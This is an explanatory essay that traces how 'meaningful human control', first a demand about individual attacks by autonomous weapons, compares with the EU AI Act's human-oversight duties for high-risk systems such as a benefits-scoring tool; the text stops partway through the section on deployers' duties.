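# How the Meaning of Human Control Shifted from a Limit on Lethal Force to a Compliance Requirement

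## What human control means for weapons and in AI law

Meaningful human control is a demand about weapons, put forward in 2013 by Article 36, a British NGO that works on legal limits to weapons. Article 36 called for people to keep substantial, not merely nominal, control over each individual attack, and for states to prohibit weapons and attacks that lack it. Similar language has since entered civilian law. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires companies and public bodies to arrange "human oversight" of certain AI systems, so that people can monitor, understand, override and stop a system while it is in use. The rules behind the two terms differ in what they cover, whom they bind and what happens when someone breaks them, and people still disagree about whether the wider use improved the original idea or diluted it.

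### Autonomous weapons and the "attack"

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes respect for the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects its targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that a person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure signals such as heat, shape or movement. The weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of one type of military vehicle. The person who switched the weapon on has not chosen the particular vehicle and probably will not know exactly when or where the strike will come.

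A weapon can meet this definition without AI. Landmines do, and so do some of the guns that shoot down incoming missiles at close range. The weapon must itself perform the "critical functions", which the report of the ICRC's *Expert Meeting* (2016) identified as selecting and attacking targets. A drone that navigates by itself but fires only at a target that a person has picked therefore does not meet the definition, and neither does software that only recommends targets to an officer.

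Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly within narrow limits. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, and most of the weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. In almost all cases, an operator, the person who runs or supervises the weapon, watches in real time and can step in. Mines are the exception, and their harm to civilians is well known. The ICRC is worried about the trend toward offensive weapons used against more kinds of targets in more kinds of places.

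The main duties of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how parties may fight an armed conflict, apply to each attack. Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Distinction requires the attacking side to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacking side to take care beforehand, for instance by checking what the target is, and the Protocol addresses part of this duty to the people "who plan or decide upon an attack".

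What counts as one attack determines how often someone must judge whether the weapon's use is lawful. If a weapon strikes ten vehicles over two days, the law requires ten judgments if each strike is an attack, but only one if the whole operation is a single attack. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on this. It counts each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but treats every attack as starting when the weapon is activated, since nobody can assess anything between activation and strike. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike it could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints on the targets and the surroundings.

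Article 36's 2016 briefing *Key elements of meaningful human control* warns that the more broadly lawyers interpret the word "attack", the more they dilute human judgment, until it becomes meaningless.

### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The AI Act starts from products and their uses. It prohibits some practices and permits "high-risk" systems if the bodies responsible meet duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The list of high-risk uses in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. According to the Act's *Recital 58*, these systems are high-risk because claimants typically depend on the payments and are in a vulnerable position toward the authority, so the system can affect both their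 livelihood and their fundamental rights. A tool that only indicates who should assess an application falls outside the category, according to an example from the European Commission.

Most of the duties in the Act fall on providers and deployers. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the articles that define them. A provider develops an AI system, or has another body develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a procedure called "conformity assessment".

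Readers who know the weapons debate may misread the term "operator" in the same definitions. In the Act, it means a provider, a deployer, an importer, a distributor or another body in the supply chain, so it is usually an organization rather than the person at the controls, as it is for weapons.

### A munition and a benefits office

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until there is a target to hit. With some, an operator chooses the target, while others have a mode in which sensor readings trigger the strike. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's mobile radar and has an operator launch a munition in this mode over a stretch of road, set to strike the first object that matches the radar's profile.

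The demand in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) concerns this attack alone. The commander and the operator need adequate information about the road, why an object would count as a target, and the effects of the explosion. A person has to start the attack by a positive action, and the people responsible have to answer for the outcome. Without such control, the attack must not go ahead, however valuable the radar. The munition might still meet the demand, since a shorter flight or an emptier road makes it easier for the people who launch it to predict what it will hit.

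Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that scores claimants on how likely they are to qualify for housing assistance. Caseworkers see the score and decide on the payment. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the software company, as the provider, to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". *Article 9* requires the company to manage the system's risks over its "entire lifecycle" and reduce them until the remaining risk can be judged acceptable. *Article 26* requires the agency, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it.

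If a caseworker follows a faulty score and a family loses its rent money, the family can complain to the supervising authority and obtain an explanation of the decision. But the wrong decision does not by itself show that anyone broke the oversight duty. Whether anyone did depends on how the company and the agency had set up oversight beforehand.

Set next to each other, the two cases come apart on five points.

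| | The munition: human control over an attack | The benefits system: human oversight under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What people control | One attack | A system over its life |
| Who must control it | The commander and the operator | The provider and the deployer, as organizations that assign staff to the task |
| When | At the attack, which for an autonomous weapon means by the moment of activation | From design to retirement, with oversight by staff while the system is in use |
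| Form of the rule | A prohibition: no control, no attack | A duty to reduce risk, which grows with the risk and the context |
| What follows from failure | The attack is unlawful | The organization must correct the failure or suspend the system, and may have to pay a fine |

The comparison sets a statute beside a rule that campaigners want, which is what the munition's column describes. Article 36 itself wrote in 2013 that existing rules neither explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons nor explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack, and states have not agreed on a treaty since. Under current law, the attack on the radar is unlawful if it breaches distinction, proportionality or another existing duty. It is disputed whether a lack of human control would be enough on its own to make it unlawful.

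The other column covers only high-risk systems. The AI Act also prohibits some practices outright, with heavier penalties. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the fine ceilings as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of most duties of operators, as the Act defines that term. As of December 2026, neither column describes a rule in full operation. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, so the benefits agency does not have to meet them yet.

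### From 2013 to November 2026

Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012, and by April 2013 it was asking for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (Kakko, 2022) traces the phrase to a 2014 report, but Article 36 had used it a year earlier. Also in 2013, Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, raised autonomous weapons in a report to the UN Human Rights Council. States led by France then moved the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members restrict particular weapons by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed it there since 2017, and in 2019 the states agreed on eleven guiding principles by consensus. The language of human control reached civilian policy through non-binding ethics guidelines. Most AI initiatives were non-binding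 when the EU opted for binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The AI Act was proposed in 2021. European Sources Online records the Council's position in December 2022, the Parliament's in June 2023 and the signing on June 13, 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. An amendment postponing the high-risk duties, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. On November 21, 2026, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that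 Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The GGE now has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states have yet to decide whether it will be binding.

### One concept that changed, or two concepts

The munition and the benefits system cannot fall under the same rule. The rule for weapons applies to commanders and operators in war, while the rule in the AI Act applies to companies and public bodies in civilian life. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that people market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of body does so. The justification, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for military systems. A compromise draft from the Council's Slovenian presidency, quoted by ECNL (2022), had already tied this reasoning to "the use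 of lethal force". The exclusion's boundary is unclear because national security and ordinary public security are hard to tell apart, as a contributor to Verfassungsblog points out, but the munition clearly falls inside it and the benefits system clearly falls outside.

So the AI Act did not relax any of a commander's duties. If the civilian rule weakened the demand for human control of weapons, it did so because diplomats and lawyers came to read the same words as a milder requirement.

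The claim that the meaning of human control "shifted" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that one concept changed: civilian policy adopted Article 36's demand but altered its content, so that people who now ask for human control no longer ask for what the campaigners wanted. It can also mean that a second concept developed under a similar name while the demand about attacks stayed the same. The charge of dilution is far more serious in the first case, because in the second the campaigners' slogan may have lost some clarity but their demand is intact.

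There is some evidence for each reading. Article 14 of the AI Act does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", and civilian engineering had its own tradition to draw on. The ICRC (2019) observed that industry standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set stringent requirements for human supervision, intervention and deactivation. It used those standards to support its views on weapons, so in that instance the weapons debate borrowed from civilian practice. The weapons meaning is also still in use. When the November conference failed to agree on a mandate, the ICRC (2026) expressed regret and called again for binding rules, which by Jurist's account are to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Days later the organization's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) published her statement under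 a title rejecting any weapon that would put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

Other writers treat human control as a single idea across military and civilian AI. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, an article from winter 2024, follows the phrase from autonomous weapons to self-driving cars and AI in medicine without suggesting that its meaning changes. Kakko expects that a requirement for such control in either the military or the civilian domain would most likely spill over into the other. The Ploughshares article also reports a complaint from Heather Roff, the researcher who refined the phrase with Article 36's director, Richard Moyes. In her view, it has come to mean a degree of physical control that nobody expects, or could have, over weapons in general. If she is right, the concept became stricter within the weapons debate rather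 than being diluted.

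## The case for human control as a limit on individual attacks

Article 36 repeated its 2013 demand in 2014, when Thomas Nash called on its behalf for states to prohibit weapons and attacks without meaningful human control. In April 2016, two briefings for diplomats meeting in Geneva defended the demand more fully. One came from Article 36 and the other was Roff and Moyes, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

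Article 36 starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a light comes on, without clearly understanding what he is doing, does not control the attack in any substantive sense. Article 36 uses "meaningful" to describe the kind of control missing in the second case. When critics called the word vague, Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out the content, and that "meaningful" at least suggests human meaning rather than "something administrative, technical or bureaucratic". The AI Act's duties to keep logs and assign trained staff are administrative in this sense.

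Article 36 also described its phrase as a way to structure a debate, not to conclude it. This is compatible with Nash's stronger-sounding call for a prohibition, because states could first agree that an attack below some threshold of control is unlawful and then negotiate the threshold. Article 36 proposed defining "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as weapons with elements of autonomy that lack the necessary human control, so that negotiating the definition would settle what the prohibition covers.

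### Four elements of control

Both briefings list the same four elements. The example of the munition circling over a road in search of a radar shows what these would mean in practice.

Roff and Moyes argue that the technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The munition should respond to a radar in the same way each time, and if a part breaks, the munition should fail without causing a catastrophe. Operators should be able to find out why it is heading for one object rather than another, through an interface that suits soldiers in the field and not just an ideal user in a laboratory.

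The people who plan the attack need accurate information about the weapon, the place and the outcome they want. This includes whether the warhead throws fragments across the whole road or punches a narrow hole in one vehicle. The commander's own aims can also change after launch, which Article 36 gives as another reason to keep the flight short. The kind of terrain matters as well as its size, since a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small stretch of land.

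A person must then launch the munition while this information is still accurate, and if the flight is long, someone may need to be able to cancel the attack. The last element is accountability, which Article 36 applies to the commander, the people who build and maintain the weapon, and those who supply the information. Roff and Moyes think accountability matters before the attack as well as after it, because people behave differently when they know they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

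All four elements come in degrees, and neither briefing sets a minimum level for any of them. Roff and Moyes also apply control to three periods: design and training before a war, attacks during it, and accountability afterward. This is closer to the AI Act's life-cycle duties than one would expect from a demand about attacks. But Roff and Moyes clearly treat control during attacks as the most important. They want control in design and accountability because they are concerned about control during attacks, and they do not accept a general's orders for a whole operation as a substitute for control over individual attacks.

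### Why each attack needs its own decision

The legal argument in the two briefings runs as follows.

1. IHL binds people. A weapon that strikes the heat pattern of an armored vehicle is running a process, not applying the law, and a person must have judged that using this process here is lawful.
2. People must make this judgment about particular attacks. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution attach to each attack and depend on the circumstances at the time: destroying the objective must offer a military advantage then, and those who plan the attack must cancel or suspend it if necessary.
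3. A weapon therefore may not go on from one attack to the next until a person has judged the next one and can act on that judgment.
4. The law does not fix the size of an attack. One attack can include several strikes on several targets. If lawyers accept larger and larger attacks, one decision can cover any number of strikes without anyone formally breaking a rule.
5. States should therefore require human control over each attack, and should keep "attack" at the tactical level, where units fight, below the level of whole operations or campaigns.

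This objection does not depend on how well the weapon performs. Even if it could tell trucks from buses better than any soldier, Article 36 would still object to programming the legal judgment into it, because the Protocol assigns that judgment to people, case by case.

Some invented numbers show why the size of an attack matters. A commander authorizes one strike on one truck. She has watched the road for an hour, and there is a 2 percent chance that the strike hits something she would not have approved. If she does this fifty times in a week, with fresh information each time, she should expect one mistake. Now suppose that on Monday she gives a single authorization for fifty strikes, spread evenly through Sunday. Nobody updates the information, so the chance of a bad strike rises by two points a day, from 2 percent on Monday to 14 percent on Sunday. The average is 8 percent. She should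 expect four mistakes, and she made only one decision at which she could have prevented them. (How much worse the second case is depends on how fast the information goes stale. In an empty desert it might hardly do so at all.)

Treating many strikes as one attack can also hide a strike that would be unlawful on its own. Suppose forty-nine of the fifty strikes each destroy a truck and endanger nobody, but the commander expects the last to destroy a truck beside a market and kill ten civilians. Ten deaths for one truck look excessive. Over the whole week, though, the expected ratio is one death for every five trucks, so a lawyer who treats the week as one attack might approve the strike.

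Britain, France, Germany and several other states hold that military advantage must be assessed for the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this only for a finite event made up of related strikes, such as a wave of loitering weapons against several radars in one air-defense system, and not for strikes on fifty unrelated trucks.

Some governments have also placed human control at stages well before the individual strike. Israel held that a requirement of meaningful human control was unnecessary because human judgment was already part of the design, testing and deployment of weapons. The Dutch government's "wider loop" approach puts control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), reply that this may be enough for targets that planners already know and can map, but does not help with targets that appear later, especially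 when the weapon can loiter for hours above a place where civilians live.

The ICRC would require the strike beside the market to be lawful by itself, but would let the commander make all fifty judgments when she authorizes the strikes on Monday, if she can vouch for each one. Article 36 and Roff and Moyes would make the weapon wait for a person between attacks. But they let one attack contain several strikes, so whether the weapon must wait before its next strike depends on where an attack ends.

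The argument is weakest on how much a single authorization can cover. Article 36 imagines a group of fighting vehicles. If the vehicles are together in an area the commander knows, it may be reasonable for her to authorize strikes on all of them at once. As they spread out, she understands the situation less well, and at some point a single authorization stops being reasonable. The argument gives states a good reason to set a limit and some idea of what it should depend on, but Article 36 does not say where the limit is and concedes that the law does not specify it either.

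In a weapons review, a state checks whether its armed forces can use a new weapon in lawful attacks. Article 36 was dissatisfied with these reviews because, if using the weapon leads people to accept a broader idea of what an attack is, the legal test gets easier to pass as the technology spreads.

### Dignity, and the case for a ban

States could change the law, which limits a purely legal argument but not the moral one. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum for the same Geneva meeting, contains two versions of the moral argument.

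One argument for human control is that people sometimes hold their fire because they feel the weight of taking a life or pity the person in front of them. Machines feel nothing, so letting them make the choice removes this check on killing. This is a claim about consequences, so evidence could count against it. Soldiers also kill out of fear or anger, which machines do not feel either.

The dignity argument applies regardless of how many people die. Human Rights Watch argues that because a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life or the significance of its loss, letting it determine who dies deprives both soldiers and civilians of their inherent dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the same wrong from the side of the victim, who cannot appeal to the humanity he shares with his attackers because none of them is deciding whether he dies. If this is right, a weapon that made fewer mistakes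 than soldiers would still wrong the people it killed.

Artillery is a problem for this view. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it, and the soldiers there cannot appeal to him either, yet few people think that artillery as such violates human dignity. A defender can answer that somebody decided to shell that trench at that moment and can be made to explain why. This seems a fair answer, but it makes the moral argument depend, like the legal one, on a human decision about the particular attack, so it raises the same question of how large an attack may be. The moral argument also does not apply to weapons that shoot down missiles, because their targets are not people.

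Human Rights Watch wants human control over individual attacks, not just over operations, and claims that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee it. The claim is partly true by definition, because the organization defines those weapons as ones that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. It is still debatable whether a milder rule would fail to guarantee that control.

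Under existing criminal law, a commander may escape punishment for what an autonomous weapon did because he did not intend the unlawful strike and could not have prevented it. If the law required meaningful human control, he could be liable for using a weapon without it, whether or not the weapon did anything unlawful. A court would not have to establish what he expected the weapon to hit, but it would still have to decide whether he had control. That is easy when nobody did anything after launch and hard when control was partial.

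The other argument comes from the history of mines. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. States first restricted landmines through a protocol in 1980 and a stricter one in 1996, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine could stay active. According to the ICRC, an overwhelming majority of states then judged these rules insufficient for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they adopted a ban. The ban covers mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign that human control was a key factor in deciding what to prohibit.

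The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is the memorandum's best evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the memorandum draws. The treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal, so it favors a ban on weapons that people trigger by their presence, but is little evidence for or against banning weapons that radars or missiles trigger. The ban also did not strictly guarantee anything. The ICRC credits it with a vast decrease in victims, but some military powers have been reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do.

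### Weapons too fast for approval

Suppose that an anti-ship missile flies at 300 meters per second and the gun that is the ship's last defense can reach it only within 1,500 meters. The crew has five seconds to respond, or less than one second per missile if six arrive together. Nobody can look at each missile, judge it and press a button in that time. If human control means that a person approves every engagement, navies would have to switch these guns off, and armies could not use Israel's Iron Dome or Germany's MANTIS, which intercept rockets and shells.

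The 2016 briefings leave two ways around this. One is to treat the defense of the ship as a single attack with many engagements, which a person authorizes by switching on the gun when a raid seems likely. That person knows roughly what the gun will do, because the area is small, the period is short, and very few other things behave like a missile. This is sensible, but it depends on stretching the meaning of "attack", which both briefings warn about.

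Roff and Moyes write that "timely" intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system may do the intervening. This concedes too much, because if one machine checking another counts as human control, a government could describe almost any weapon as being under human control.

Under the ICRC's approach to the duty of precaution, someone who uses a weapon too fast for human intervention is not excused from precautions that would have been feasible with a slower one, and the law may even require the slower weapon. A patrol looking for trucks usually has a slower option that would work, while a ship with five seconds to stop a missile does not. An exception for missile defense on these terms would therefore be hard to extend to attacks in general.

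Amoroso and Tamburrini give the most detailed reply. They think human control has three purposes: to catch the weapon's errors before they harm civilians, to keep someone answerable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. They argue that a single formula for all weapons would either ban systems whose lawfulness nobody has disputed or permit too much, so they make strict control the default and let states agree on exceptions. Each exception is an if-then rule that sets the level of control that is enough for a weapon with a given task in a given setting. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

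| Level | Division of work | When Amoroso and Tamburrini allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Default |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack | By exception, for targets that people fixed at the planning stage, or for people and crewed objects in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas |
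| 4 | A program selects and engages, while a person supervises and can abort | By exception, for purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless time and space are so narrow that every targeting decision is traceable to a person |

A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is harder to predict, which is a reason for levels 1 and 2. The munition over the road is at level 5, and they would not allow it in that mode.

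Amoroso and Tamburrini apply the scheme to the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches a "kill box" that the operator has marked out and hits what it finds there. The operator must already believe that the box contains valid targets, or the missile is wasted. They call the case borderline but refuse to make an exception, because the missile, not the operator, selects which object to hit. They add that an early version, which had only this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person pick the target by laser. The episode supports their position, but those rules applied to one campaign and do not show that Britain considered the mode unlawful or wrong everywhere.

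For the commander, the scheme is still mostly a bright line, a rule that forbids an act once a stated condition holds, with no weighing of costs and benefits. (Some writers doubt that the original demand ever drew one.) She checks whether her weapon, its task and the setting are on the agreed list, and if they are not, she may not use it below level 2, however valuable the target. The states that negotiated the list have already weighed the costs and benefits. The rule is less clear where an exception depends on her own assessment, such as whether civilians are really absent from a stretch of desert. It is least clear at level 5, because "so narrow that every decision is traceable to a person" is a matter of degree, and a government trying to justify a weapon would presumably start there. The list of exceptions can also grow. With those reservations, the scheme remains a prohibition, and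 it answers the objection about missile defense without giving a machine the job of intervening.

### The ICRC's ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons mainly by what they target. In its December 2025 position paper, it calls for a treaty that would prohibit two groups of them: those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August. The others would stay legal, with limits on their targets, how long and over how wide an area they operate, and the number of strikes. Armed forces could use them only where there are no civilians, and only under the supervision of someone who can intervene and switch them off.

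The ICRC bases the ban on weapons that target people mostly on law. A soldier can cease to be a lawful target in seconds, if he is wounded or surrenders. There is no single agreed sign of surrender, and some states take a white flag to mean only a wish to negotiate. A man who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder it. Civilians are no easier to classify, because their protection can depend on why they act. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he takes part in the fighting. A target profile cannot contain these distinctions, and whoever activates the weapon cannot make them in advance for people who have not yet appeared.

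The status of objects varies less. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature and remains one, but a bus that carries troops is an objective only while it carries them. A weapon set to detect the kind of utility truck that soldiers have borrowed will also detect the trucks in which families are fleeing. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The munition over the road could strike under this rule because its target is a radar, provided that the road is empty of civilians, the flight is short and someone can cancel the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would insist that a person at least approve the strike.

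Both of the ICRC's limits on targets are easier to apply than a threshold of control, because they require knowing what sets the weapon off rather than measuring how meaningful the control was. The idea of the individual attack remains in the limits on duration and area, which the ICRC (2022) justified in an earlier statement of its position as enabling human judgment and control "in relation to a specific attack".

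The ICRC's narrower ban does not fully address one of the ICRC's own objections, that autonomous weapons diminish the dignity of the people they are used against. The ban would not cover a weapon that targets tanks, because its target profile is not a person, yet the tank's crew would die without anyone having decided about them. Amoroso and Tamburrini put crewed vehicles in the same class as people and require approval for attacks on both. The ICRC's ban has a stronger basis in existing practice, since armed forces now use these weapons mainly against objects.

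In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offered states treaty language prohibiting weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. It also supports the ban on grounds unrelated to the battlefield, because police forces and armed groups may acquire such weapons once they exist. The draft that states were considering at the time contained neither this ban nor the restriction to objectives by nature. On December 3, after the Review Conference had ended without a mandate to negotiate, the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which urges states to take up the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons again.

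## How the EU AI Act makes human oversight a duty of companies and public bodies

The proposals for weapons all depend on someone deciding whether an attack may go ahead. The AI Act instead divides tasks between the company that builds a high-risk system and the body that uses it, without requiring a person to approve each individual decision. Oversight should result from the two sets of tasks together. The housing-assistance tool, with scores from 0 to 100, shows how this will work once the postponed duties apply.

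### A tool that only advises

A tool that only advises a caseworker can still fall under the Act's duties, even though a person makes the decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a high-risk system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefits. It also classes a system that flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, even though a case handler investigates each flagged claim, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. A tool that summarizes medical reports is exempt if the case handler has to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a person's involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change what the system is for.

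In the weapons debate, software that only recommends targets does not count as an autonomous weapon, because a person is still involved. The AI Act's rule is broader in this respect than the ICRC's proposed treaty would be.

### The company's risk file

The company starts with risk management. Under Article 9, it must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks it discovers after the sale, and adopt measures against them. It must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm minors or other vulnerable groups.

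Suppose the engineers suspect that the tool underrates people with irregular incomes, because most applicants in its training data had salaries. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the company has defined beforehand. The company decides that at most 3 percent of eligible applicants may get a score low enough to suggest a refusal. It tests the tool on 10,000 eligible applicants, and 300 of them, or 3 percent, score that low, so the tool passes. But 1,000 of the 10,000 have irregular incomes, and 120 of the 300 low scores are theirs. The error rate is 12 percent for them and 2 percent for everyone else.

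If the company had also set a threshold for each group, the tool would have failed. Article 9 requires only that the thresholds be "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves the first choice to the company. (An authority could later object that a single overall threshold was inappropriate for a benefits tool, and it would have a good case.)

The company must first reduce this problem through design, as far as is technically feasible. It retrains the tool on more applicants with irregular incomes, which reduces the 120 low scores to 50. As a control for the remaining errors, it adds an on-screen warning that appears when an income is irregular and prompts the caseworker to check bank statements. It also gives the agency information and, where appropriate, training. Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or through technical information,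 so the company does not have to deal with every cause of bad decisions. If the agency allows four minutes per application, the company should take that into account as part of the likely context of use, but it cannot hire more caseworkers for the agency.

After these steps, 230 of the 10,000 eligible applicants still get a score that suggests a refusal. The company may sell the tool if the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify an acceptable level of risk or who decides, so at this stage the company decides for itself. It supports its decision with a risk file that contains the hazards, the thresholds, the test results and the reasons for accepting the remaining errors. Nobody outside the company has to read this file before the tool is sold.

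### The caseworker's screen

The oversight that Article 14 requires is meant to prevent or minimize risks, "in particular where such risks persist" after the company has met the other requirements. In the example, oversight is largely for the 230 people whom testing and retraining did not help. For Article 36, human control is what makes an attack permissible, whereas in the AI Act it is one of several safeguards.

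The company can build oversight measures into the tool, identify measures for the agency to carry out, or do both. For example, it might hide the score until the caseworker has recorded her own first opinion, and it might instruct the agency to have a second caseworker reread every tenth refusal. The measures must be proportionate to the risks, the tool's autonomy and the context, so a tool that only sorted the queue would need less oversight, and one that refused applications by itself would need more.

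Article 14(4) lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do. The examples in the table's right-hand column are invented, since the article mentions few concrete features apart from interpretation tools and a stop button.

| Paragraph | What the overseer must be able to do | What the company could provide |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A page on known weak points, such as irregular incomes, and a weekly chart of scores by type of applicant |
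| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have led one to reject it | Practice cases with wrong scores, and a monthly count of how often each caseworker departs from the score |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The facts that raised or lowered the score, and a note that a score of 40 does not mean a 40 percent chance of qualifying |
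| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that sets the score aside |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A switch that ends scoring for the whole office and passes applications to caseworkers without scores |

The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so the company may argue that some items need little work in its case. Two of them also demand less than a quick reading suggests. Paragraph (b) is about awareness of automation bias: a caseworker who knows about the tendency and gives in to it anyway has had everything that the paragraph requires the company to provide. Paragraph (d) gives her the power to override a score but no duty to consider doing so. If she agrees with every score for a year, that alone does not put the company in breach, though it ought to worry whoever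 reads the monthly count. (Whether designs like these change people's decisions is an empirical question, and Article 14 does not settle it.)

The company can use its instructions for use and its test results to show compliance. Article 9 requires the tests to ensure that the system meets the other design requirements, including those in Article 14, so the company needs to test oversight as well as accuracy. It could ask twenty caseworkers to process fifty applications each, some with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many of those scores they correct. Article 14 does not prescribe this trial or any pass mark.

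### Who checks the tool before the sale

The company must also run a quality management system, documented in policies, procedures and instructions. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen things the system must include, among them the risk management system, test procedures, data management, the reporting of serious incidents, and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A small company may run the system on a smaller scale, but its product must still provide the same level of protection.

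The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself. The scoring tool does not need a "notified body", an outside organization designated by a government, which must assess some other products in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including benefits tools, follow a procedure based on "internal control". Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists three steps. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the design requirements, including Articles 9 and 14. It also verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the tool after the sale match the documentation.

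If the company is satisfied that the tool complies, it draws up a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the tool. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists these steps among the provider's duties. The business that stands to profit from the sale is therefore the only one that has to assess the tool beforehand. EU law treats many ordinary products this way, and a company that signs a false declaration takes a legal risk. But the first outsider to read the risk file may well be an investigator who requests it after a complaint.

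The rules are stricter for biometric systems. A company that has not fully applied the relevant technical standards to such a system must involve a notified body. The Commission may extend that procedure to benefits tools and other uses on the list, but must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. However, if a system continues to learn after the sale, a change does not count as substantial if the company already described it in the documentation for the first assessment. By its third year, a caseworker's tool can therefore behave differently from the version the company assessed, without a new assessment.

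### The agency's staff

Before using the tool, the agency must confirm that the tool is registered in the EU database, because Article 26 forbids public authorities to use unregistered ones. The agency must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

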